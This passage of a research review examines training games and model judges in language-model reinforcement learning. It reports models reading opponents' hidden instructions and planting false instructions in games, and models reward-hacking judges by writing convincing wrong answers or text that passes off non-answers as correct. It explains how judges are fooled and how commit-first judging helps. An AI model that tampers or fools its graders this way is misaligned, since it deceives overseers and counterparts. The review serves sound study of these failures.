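| Tampering with the game | The model reads or changes files that it was meant to leave alone | Any game that gives the model access to files or code |

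Some of these ways of winning can involve real reasoning. Bluffing is part of good poker, and a challenger that checks a correct draft before accepting it has done useful work.

### Tampering with the game

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often models tamper when they have the chance. They gave models text-based games and a simulated file system in which they had planted forbidden advantages. In the two-player games, one file contained both players' private instructions. The game inserted the contents of another file into the opponent's view at every turn, so a model could use that file to send the opponent false instructions. A program recorded every attempt, so the count did not depend on anyone's interpretation.

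Twelve models played eight two-player games, including Battleship, an auction and several negotiations, in runs of three games in a row. They read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of runs on average. Five of the models never did this, and GLM-5.1 did it most often, in 60% of runs. The models tried to edit the opponent's view in 3.8% of runs on average. Most of those attempts came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tried in 31.4% of its runs. Telling the models that their opponent was weak or strong made little difference.

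In one negotiation over how to split two dollars, Gemini read that its opponent needed only 50 cents for bus fare and offered exactly that. In another run, it planned to insert an instruction telling the opponent to accept any offer, even nothing. Across the benchmark, reading a planted solution to a single-player puzzle reliably raised the win rate, but other hacks had mixed effects.

In the single-player games, models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder, and explicit instructions not to hack made this less common but did not stop it. In Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. A stronger rival could also increase hacking if it makes honest wins rarer, but Roth and colleagues did not test this.

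Their experiments tested existing models without training them on the games. It is also not always clear whether a model was cheating or curious, since it may open a file just to see what is there. The prompts included an instruction to follow the rules of the game but did not forbid looking at other files. The model's motive would matter less in training, because reading the file would become more common either way if it led to more wins.

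### Where the comparison with Go is weak

KataGo did not learn while an adversary trained against it, whereas the rivals in Agon and SPIRAL learn throughout. Longer self-play can also make a program harder to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), agents trained to beat a Liar's Poker program earned about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 training steps, but about 0.25 against versions with much more training. The 0.25 is a lower bound, because a better exploiter might earn more. In the Go arms race, learning on both sides also made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

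Another difference is that Wang and colleagues started their adversary from a random network, partly so that it would look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger Go player. A language model enters a training game already able to solve many problems, and improving that ability may sometimes be the easiest way to win.

In other respects, Go should be easier to defend than language. A Go player has a limited set of legal moves each turn, while a language model can write almost anything to its rival. KataGo was still exploited, even though it was far better at Go than any human.

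Go and Agon differ most in what counts as a win. In Go, capturing a ring of stones by trickery is worth as much as winning by sound play. In Agon, a wrong solution earns no reward even if the rival's draft was also wrong, so causing the rival to fail is not rewarded by itself. The comparison with Go holds better for games in which a model's judgement decides the reward.

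## What the reward pays for when an answer key decides

In Agon, the answer key scores both models, and the rival affects the challenger's reward only through a bonus. Let b be the challenger's solution and a the draft it read, and let c equal 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving out the small format bonus, Beliaev compared two rewards for the challenger:

Cooperative: R = 2c(b)

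Competitive: R = 2c(b) + c(b)(1 − c(a))

The last term, the conversion bonus, adds 1 when the challenger is right and the draft was wrong, and 0 otherwise.

### The arithmetic of the bonus

Suppose the drafter writes four drafts for a problem and the first two are right. The challenger writes one solution for each draft, and the first and third solutions are right.

| Draft | Challenger's solution | Cooperative reward | Cooperative advantage | Competitive reward | Competitive advantage |
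|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.96 |

The competitive rewards have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30. The bonus gives the solution that corrected a wrong draft more than twice the weight of the one that followed a correct draft. It treats the two failures the same, although failing after reading a correct draft seems worse.

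A simpler way to reward winning is to subtract the rival's result. Beliaev tried this by adding the margin c(b) − c(a) to the cooperative reward, which gives 3c(b) − c(a). In the example, the rewards become 2, −1, 3 and 0, and the advantages 0.63, −1.26, 1.26 and −0.63. This also seems to favour the solution that beat its draft, but the preference disappears when averaged over many groups. The challenger cannot change the draft it was dealt. It can change only p, its probability of solving the problem after reading that draft, and its average reward is

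(reward if wrong) + p × (reward if right − reward if wrong)

So only the gap between the two rewards gives the challenger an incentive to raise p. With the margin, the gap is 3 after a right draft (2 against −1) and 3 after a wrong one (3 against 0). With the cooperative reward, it is 2 in both cases. Scaling every reward by the same number doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the margin pushes the model in the same direction as the cooperative reward. The conversion bonus makes the gap 2 after a right draft and 3 after a wrong one, which gives the challenger more incentive to improve where the rival failed.

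This argument is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) explains, the standard deviation depends on every reward in the group, including that of the answer being scored, so terms that should average out can leave a small remainder. Agon's results fit the approximation. The margin version scored 49% and the cooperative pair 46%, a difference well within chance.

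The bonus also cancels if the whole group faces the same draft. In the example, the rewards are 3, 0, 3 and 0 if that draft is wrong, and 2, 0, 2 and 0 if it is right. Both sets give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the same as with no bonus. Beliaev trained a version in which the reward used one draft per problem and the challenger never saw the draft. That version scored 32%, close to GRPO's 30%.

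The same cancellation happens in Agon whenever all eight drafts for a problem are wrong or all eight are right. If the drafter solves a problem one time in ten, all eight drafts fail about 43% of the time, so the competition bonus often adds nothing to the training signal on the hardest problems.

Giving each solution its own draft preserves the bonus but adds luck, because a solution's advantage then depends on the quality of the draft it drew as well as the quality of the challenger's work. Sakib studied the same mix of luck and skill in agents whose tools fail at random, by giving every attempt at a task the same failures. Final success rose by 5.1 percentage points on average, but learning was not faster by the measure Sakib had fixed in advance. Agon could not use this method, because giving every attempt the same draft would cancel the bonus.

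### What the rival's draft is worth

Neither model in Agon gains directly by fooling the other, since a wrong solution earns no correctness reward and the drafter's reward does not depend on the challenger. The challenger would still benefit from a weaker rival, because every wrong draft gives it a chance to earn an extra point. But GRPO credits a solution only with its own reward, which does not include any harm the solution might do to the rival's later training.

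The challenger can still take a shortcut by copying the answer that a draft implies. If drafts are right 46% of the time, as those of Agon's trained drafter were, a challenger that copies every draft earns 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 on average under either reward. A challenger that ignores the drafts and solves 46% of problems on its own also earns 0.92 under the cooperative reward. Under the competitive reward, it earns an average bonus of 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25, if its errors are unrelated to the drafter's. The competitive reward therefore favors independent work over copying, but only if the two models fail on at least some different problems.

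On yes-or-no questions, the bonus would favour a cruder trick. A challenger that always contradicts the draft is right, and earns 3, whenever the draft is wrong. If drafts are right with probability q, contradicting them earns 3(1 − q) on average and copying them earns 2q, so contradicting earns more whenever q is below 60%. Beliaev removed yes-or-no questions from the mathematics problems, which prevents this. The challenger might still learn which mistakes its rival tends to make, such as dropping a minus sign, and reverse them without solving the problem. This would be exploitation if the skill didn't help with another drafter's mistakes. Beliaev did not test the challengers on drafts from models outside the pair.

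Models can benefit greatly from another model's reasoning even without being trained to use it. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave weaker models increasingly long portions of the reasoning that stronger models had written. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the weaker models and the model in Agon's main experiment, solved 16% of a set of AIME problems alone, while the stronger models solved 70% to 84%. Given the complete reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.17 points of the stronger ones on average.

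When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes on AIME came only after the right answer had appeared in the text, but when they could continue reasoning, 88% came before it appeared. Agon's challenger can reason for as long as its token limit allows, so a draft can still supply much of the solution even when the final answer is withheld.

Training can make a model dependent on this help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model that always received a full worked solution as a hint during training. It reached 95.2% accuracy when the hints were correct, but only 20.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps, even though the model was instructed to use the hint only if it was helpful. Agon's challenger would gain less from relying on what it reads, since the untrained model that writes the first drafts solves only 23% of the problems.

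*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how much success with help carries over to solving alone. The formula uses a measure of reliance, ρ, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the model's correct solutions are with the hint than without it. Then

p(alone) ≥ p(with hint) × e^(−ρ)

If a model succeeds 60% of the time with a hint, and its correct solutions are just as probable without the hint, ρ is zero and the model succeeds at least 60% of the time without it. If the hint typically makes those solutions four times as probable, the guaranteed minimum falls to 15%. Solutions can run to thousands of tokens, so small differences in probability at each token can multiply into a ratio so large that the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. Nothing in Agon's reward keeps ρ small.

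### Paying the drafter for the challenger's result

The drafter's reward ignores the challenger, and two small changes to that reward show how much depends on this. Beliaev tested neither change, so their effects on Agon are inferences from the arithmetic and from experiments on other systems.

Suppose the drafter earned an extra point whenever the challenger failed, for a total of 2c(a) + 1 − c(b). The answer key checks the drafter's final answer, but the challenger sees only the summary of the derivation. The drafter could therefore earn the maximum of 3 by solving the problem and writing a summary that misleads the challenger. On a problem it cannot solve, a convincing false derivation would earn 1, while an honest mistake that the challenger corrected would earn 0.

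Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained a model with this kind of incentive. In one role the model writes misleading hints, and in the other it solves problems with and without them. A hint's reward is the solver's success rate without it minus the success rate with it. If the solver gets seven of eight attempts right without the hint and three of eight right with it, the reward is 0.5.

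The model learned to write half-true derivations. A typical hint starts with a valid step and then adds an unjustified one, such as assuming that a symmetry in part of a figure holds everywhere. The hints also misled models that had played no part in the training, lowering the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 39.6% to 35.7% across seven benchmarks, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 78.4% to 73.2%.

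The solver nevertheless got better at working alone. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 47.8% to 58.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints, while two forms of ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%. An answer key scored every solution, so the solver earned reward only when the hints failed to mislead it, and part of its training used problems without hints. Training against a saboteur can therefore be useful as long as nobody relies on the saboteur's output. In Agon, however, the draft is also the first stage of the finished system, so a drafter trained to mislead would make the pair's answers worse.

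Suppose instead that the drafter earned an extra point whenever the challenger succeeded, for a total of 2c(a) + c(b). The easiest way for the drafter to help would be to state its answer in the summary, and the challenger would learn to copy it. Both models would earn full reward whenever the draft was right, but together they would solve no more problems than the drafter alone.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes an earlier method of training tutoring models that rewards the tutor when a simulated student solves the problem they have just discussed. The student can still see the tutor's words, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise its reward is to give away the answer. In the paper's own method, the student, a frozen language model, attempts a new variant of the problem and sees only what it wrote itself during the lesson.

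Giving away the answer no longer raised the reward, but the tutor still did it. Without a further penalty, a 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. When a language-model judge penalised tutors for giving away solutions or making false statements, the share was 31%. The student's measured gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it, on a scale where 1 means reaching a perfect score. Each figure comes from a single training run, but they suggest that removing the incentive to leak may not be enough if leaking carries no penalty.

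*CORE* (2026) uses a reward similar to the second altered reward. Several models attempt a problem alone and may then try again with a hint from a peer that succeeded. The method rewards a model for succeeding on the retry after failing alone, as Agon's bonus rewards correcting a wrong draft. But a challenger in Agon earns the bonus only after reading a wrong derivation, whereas the hint in CORE comes from a correct one, so success on the retry may show only that the model can follow a good hint.

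### What the ablations isolate

Beliaev also trained versions of Agon with one element changed at a time, all on the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Agon | 61% |
| Fixed roles: one model always drafts, the other always challenges | 52% |
| Margin instead of the conversion bonus | 49% |
| No bonus (cooperative pair) | 46% |
| One hidden draft per problem, used only in the reward | 32% |

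The main evidence for competition is the comparison between 61% and 46%, since those two versions differ only in the bonus. Their 95% confidence intervals (55.2% to 66.6% and 40.3% to 51.8%) do not overlap, although the intervals don't account for differences between training runs. The margin version's result supports the arithmetic, because a reward that includes the rival without changing the challenger's incentives did little better than no competition.

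The hidden-draft version is much less informative because it took away the visible draft and cancelled the bonus at the same time, and Beliaev tested it with one pass instead of the two used for the other versions. It therefore cannot show what competition does without an exchange of drafts. To test that, Beliaev proposes giving each solution its own hidden draft.

When the roles were fixed, the drafter never practised reading and correcting another model's work, and the score fell by nine points. The drop may mean that such practice also makes a model a better drafter. That would fit the drafter's solo score of 46%, 16 points above the GRPO model's. The challenger's copying and its knowledge of the rival's habits can't explain that gain, because the drafter had no draft to read.

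The challenger raised accuracy from 46% for the drafter to 61% for the pair. It must have corrected at least 15 of every 54 wrong drafts, or about 28%, and more if it made any correct drafts wrong.

Testing the cooperative pair's drafter alone would show how much of the gain came from competition, but Beliaev never did this. The pair's joint score gives a rough limit. With two passes, the pair solved 46%, the same as Agon's drafter did with one. Unless the pair's challenger made the drafts worse, its drafter would solve no more than 46% alone, and less if the challenger helped. So competition may well have improved the drafter, but the improvement could be anywhere from nothing to most of the 16 points.

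Seeing partial solutions during training can help a model solve problems alone later, even if it trains without a rival. In *QuestA* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with partial solutions in its prompts scored 2.82 points higher on average than one trained on the same problems without them. Neither model had help during the test. The gain is much smaller than 16 points, but the models and problems also differ from Agon's.

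Part of the 16 points may also come from finishing answers within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) warns that a model can gain accuracy this way, so a comparison between training methods partly measures how long each model's answers are. Beliaev allowed 15,000 tokens per pass, and the GRPO model's answers averaged 8,100, so some were probably cut off. Beliaev does not report how many answers from either model hit the limit.

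### A contest or a weighting scheme

Beliaev offers another explanation for the bonus, one that does not depend on competition. A problem is harder to solve after reading a wrong draft than after reading a right one, and the bonus gives more weight to success in the harder case. Agon would then be giving more weight to difficult examples, and the rival would only supply them. Beliaev's experiments do not distinguish this explanation from competitive pressure.

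Other methods weight problems by difficulty without using a rival. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) estimates a problem's difficulty from the share of the model's own answers that are correct. It gives more weight to correct answers on hard problems and a larger penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. *Harder Is Better* (2026) also weights questions by difficulty, but gives the lowest difficulty score to questions on which every answer was wrong, because they provide no correct answer to learn from.

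Agon divides by the standard deviation, which removes any extra weight for a problem as a whole, so the bonus can only shift emphasis between drafts of the same problem. If this weighting explains the gain, the model is probably learning to recover from a misleading derivation, and it might learn this just as well from a frozen model's drafts. If competition explains the gain instead, the rival's own improvement should matter.

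Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, though in a different game. They compared hints that the model kept learning to write with fixed hints prepared before training, some by the model itself and some by Gemini 3 Flash. Both fixed sets helped less. The fixed hints that the model had written itself lowered the solver's accuracy by more than five points on 8.7% of steps in the first half of training, but only 3.9% in the second. For the evolving hints, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. The fixed hints exposed the solver's weaknesses less often as training went on, and a fixed set of drafts might do the same.

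Neither explanation requires the two models in Agon to have different blind spots, and Beliaev never measured whether they do. The only evidence that they do is indirect: the cooperative pair scored 46%, while a single model trained to refine its own attempts scored 32%. That comparison also changed the number of trainable parameters and the wording of the prompt, so the gap may have nothing to do with whose errors each model could see. Whether the blind spots differ matters for the reward because a challenger that fails on the same problems as its drafter will rarely earn the bonus by working independently.

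## When a model's judgement replaces the answer key

In Agon, a convincing wrong solution earns no more than an obviously wrong one. If a model's judgement replaces the key, a solver can earn full reward for a wrong solution by convincing the judge, which Kenton and colleagues say is often easier than solving the task. Judges also do much worse without a key. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the correct answer and 0.919 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Part of the improvement arises because a judge that can see the correct answer only has to check whether the answer under review matches it.

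### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou provides the most direct evidence of the effects of training with such a judge. Qwen3-4B was both solver and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and scored every answer from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. Zhou then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

Zhou audited the result on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, using an answer key that the judge never saw and that played no part in training. The model accepted 72% of its own answers before training and an average of 94% over three runs after training. Its accuracy was 20.9% before and 20.2% after. Extending the training to five rounds left acceptance near 90% and accuracy flat.

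Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model reply in a terse format with its reasoning mode off. Zhou did this to leave many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject.

The same parameters write the answers and judge them, so acceptance could rise because the answers changed or because the judge became more lenient. To separate the two, Zhou had the untrained model judge the answers on a subset of 128 test problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after the first round, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than before, so they had not been padded to look thorough.

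*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using the model's own yes-or-no verdicts on a checklist of requirements as the reward. The model drifted towards accepting almost everything, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. A model that judges itself can raise its reward by becoming more lenient, without changing its answers.

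### The arithmetic of the gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the model's accuracy. The false-positive rate f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate m is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them mistakenly, so

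gap = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, the model's accuracy (a) was 0.209. The judge accepted 0.651 of the wrong answers (f) and rejected about 0.036 of the right ones (m). Out of 1,000 answers, it therefore accepted about 201 of the 209 right ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones, or 716 in all. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy was already 0.716 − 0.209, or about 0.51.

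Training raised it to 0.735. Nearly all of the increase came from f, which reached 0.906 in the run that Zhou calls the most conservative of the three. Accuracy and the false-negative rate barely changed.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap can never exceed 1 − a. For a model that is right 20.9% of the time, the ceiling is 0.791, and training brought the gap to 93% of it. Zhou measured the gap in several settings:

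| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, terse answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, terse answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the model reasoned step by step, the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers to accept. The negative gap on TruthfulQA means the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct. Difficulty affects the gap only by changing the model's accuracy. On hard competition problems, which the 4-billion-parameter model solved 64% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, the gap before training was only 0.086.

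The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any judge at every point in training. Zhou also uses it to forecast the gap from the model's starting accuracy, which is valid only if the model's accuracy does not fall during training.

### Separate judges, other models and code

To check whether the judge's verdicts caused the drift, Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate then tracked accuracy, which rose by 3 points. Rewarding the judge's verdicts had raised acceptance by 14 points with no gain in accuracy. This control indicates that the verdicts caused the drift, not the training method. But even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the model missed only a small gain by training on the verdicts.

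Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar experiment with GRPO and separate judges with fixed parameters. The trained models had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and each answered yes or no without reasoning first. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings in which Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems, averaged over runs, never rose by more than 4 points.

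One of the accepted solutions correctly finds that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge was the strongest of Wang's Qwen judges, with 7 billion parameters.

Accuracy fell sharply under weak judges. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while acceptance rose from 62% to 100%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached 0.98, well above the maximum of 0.67 that the model's starting accuracy would have suggested. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy did not change, and acceptance of the larger model's answers rose from 66% to 78%.

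The larger model gained 5.4 points when the answer key provided the reward, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller model had no detectable gain with either, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges.

After 50 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 points on randomly sampled answers, the kind it writes during training. When it always picked the most probable next token, its accuracy had changed by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise. Training had mostly made the model give its most likely answer more consistently. Training with the answer key had the same effect early on, so the effect is not a sign of exploitation, but it makes accuracy during training a poor measure of reasoning.

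Zhou also repeated the original experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two runs, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate rose. The same training can therefore lead a solver to exploit the judge's blind spot in some runs but not others, so one run without this problem does not show that a judge is safe.

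The problem also appears without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. The same model then judged the programs, and Zhou selected one that the judge accepted. The gap grew from 0.20 with one program to choose from to 0.588 with 16, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a program that the judge accepts. The share of selected programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The model could reason fully here, which avoids the main weakness of the GSM8K experiment. Its accuracy was low because the problems were hard for it.

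### Other judges accept the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to use a judge that played no part in training. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to four other judges and to a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
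| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the most conservative run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Every judge became easier to fool, although the model had trained only on its own verdicts. Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% on its own, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by less than two points.

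If the three judges erred independently, the panel would accept wrong answers at a rate equal to the product of the judges' individual acceptance rates. After training, that product is 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%. Before training, it is 0.651 × 0.480 × 0.764, or 24%, but the panel actually accepted 44%. The judges already shared blind spots before the model had trained on any verdict, and training produced more answers that fall into them.

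Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the reward. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Changing the voting rule would not fix this, because if an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, the panel must accept any answer that all its members accept. The model can then earn the reward with wrong answers that look right to every judge.

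Wang found weaker transfer between judges. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, while those that fooled the larger Qwen judges partly fooled it. A weak judge may have faults that other judges don't share, so a model that exploits them won't necessarily convince a different judge. Answers that fool a stronger judge probably look more like good solutions in general.

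### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's best remedy is commit-first judging. The judge must write down its own answer to the problem before it uses the answer it is grading, and it accepts that answer only if the two match.

The ordinary judge already had instructions to solve the problem independently. With stronger instructions to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the 128-problem subset. When the same judge had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view, its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or one mistake in about 90 wrong answers.

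A simple argument explains the low rate. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently and solves a share s of the problems correctly. If the answer it is grading is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. It can therefore accept a wrong answer no more often than it makes mistakes itself:

f ≤ 1 − s

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked on them properly, so its false-positive rate when working this way should not exceed 7%. The measured rate was even lower because two wrong answers seldom match. The recomputing judge's rate was 71.9%, so it cannot have been working independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the other answer anchored it.

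Zhou also used a stricter form of this judging as the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. In the Gemma experiment, with Qwen3-4B as the judge, the false-positive rate stayed below 1% in all three runs. This prevented exploitation, but accuracy stayed roughly flat in both cases, so the models did not learn to reason better.

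The results depend on an unusually large gap in accuracy between the solver and the judge. Qwen3-4B was right 20% of the time as a solver because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning, and 93% of the time as a judge because it could reason. A judge that much more accurate than the model it grades is nearly as good as an answer key. If the judge also solved only 20% of the problems, the argument would guarantee only that the false-positive rate is at most 80%, which is too weak to be useful.

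Commit-first judging helped less on the coding problems, where the judges were not so far ahead. It reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 when an 8-billion-parameter judge chose among 16 programs, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Extra room to reason may also explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved each problem itself could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode turned on. A judge with more room might have caught more errors even without committing to its own answer first.

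The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which rules out essays, advice and most other work that people want a model to judge. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a grading scheme or a set of executable tests, but has not tried this.

### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

Stronger judges do better, but not reliably. In each of the three model families Wang tested, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size also differed between families. For the smaller trained model, training closed 37% of the gap between the judge's initial false-positive rate and 100% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

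A judge can also be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still be easy to exploit in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and model-based checkers for mathematics. The model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed sets, but models exploited them more during training. The rule-based checkers often rejected right answers. Which weakness a model finds first depends on the model as well as the judge. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), it can be predicted from how often the model produces each pattern and how often the judge accepts that pattern.

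*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. The tasks were general requests with no answer key, so the researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, used each one as the reward in GRPO, and then checked the resulting models against gpt-oss-120b's judgement.

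The trained models learned to hack every judge that scored without reasoning. Their scores from these judges rose, in most cases to the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a grading scheme written by gpt-oss-120b made its scores agree more closely with that model's but did not prevent the hacking.

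When the training judge reasoned before scoring, its scores rose during training, and so did those from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge. By the usual test, which checks a weaker judge against a stronger one, training had worked. But when the researchers read 100 examples, they found that the best-scoring model had stopped doing what users asked. It consistently wrote text that misled judges into treating its failure to answer as correct.

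The trick worked on judges that were not used in training. The 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. Models trained from two other starting points did worse on the benchmark, so the full effect may depend on the starting model.

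Reasoning judges and commit-first judges both do extra work before the verdict, but a persuasive answer can steer a reasoning judge because the judge is thinking about that answer. Committing first keeps the answer out of the judge's reasoning, at least when the judge can solve the problem.

Other results are more encouraging. Dash and colleagues replaced their self-judging model with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which checked each answer against a list of separate requirements. The trained model's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with the smaller judge and 85.0% with the larger one. When the reward came from a program that checks the requirements exactly, the score reached 88.9%. The judges never saw the correct verdicts, but the gains were real, because IFEval is scored by a program that a model can't persuade. With the untrained model as the judge, the score was 73.8%, so training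 brought no improvement.

These requirements, such as including a keyword or writing a set number of bullet points, are easier to check than a chain of reasoning. A judge may be trustworthy where checking is much simpler than solving. Dash and colleagues also made self-judging workable by training the model on labelled verdicts, letting it vote several times on each requirement and penalising it for approving items in failed answers. With these changes the model's score rose slightly, to 77.0%, whereas without them the model had collapsed.

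Developers have also used model judges on hard mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write proofs, with a trained verifier supplying the reward. A second check looks for errors that the verifier has invented, and training alternates between improving the verifier and improving the proofs. The model did well on competition mathematics. Its developers put much effort into the judge, whereas Zhou and Wang used general-purpose models as judges without training them for the task. Zhou and Wang's results show how easily a judge without such training fails, but leave open how well a trained one can hold up.

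### What a model learns from its judge

Acceptance and accuracy are averages over many questions, so they can hide what a model has learned from its judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked for this in 814 training runs. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run trained on 750 questions and tested on about 750 new ones.

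Some judges rewarded wrong answers, and the models memorised those answers, but only for the questions they had trained on. Yue and Vance showed this with an artificial grader that accepted 35% of wrong answers by an arbitrary rule with no learnable pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new ones.

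Training on correct verdicts did not help much on new questions either. Models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which ones to answer than the untrained model was when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Training with the key corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions, because a reward can only favour answers that the model already gives.

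The models did pick up a judge's doubts about whole kinds of question. One judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic, for example, because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

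Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training set. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, though it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked those words, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had refused to answer for, so training had taught it to withhold the answers without removing its ability to give them.

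To check that the rejected answers were the cause, the researchers set a grader's verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. When the grader otherwise accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals if all 12 answers were accepted and 90% if all were rejected. With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the 12 raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

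Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. Models trained with the strict judges withheld about 26 known answers per 100 new questions, and so did models trained with the same number of random rejections. The judges only concentrated the refusals on certain kinds of question. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges rejected the same answers.

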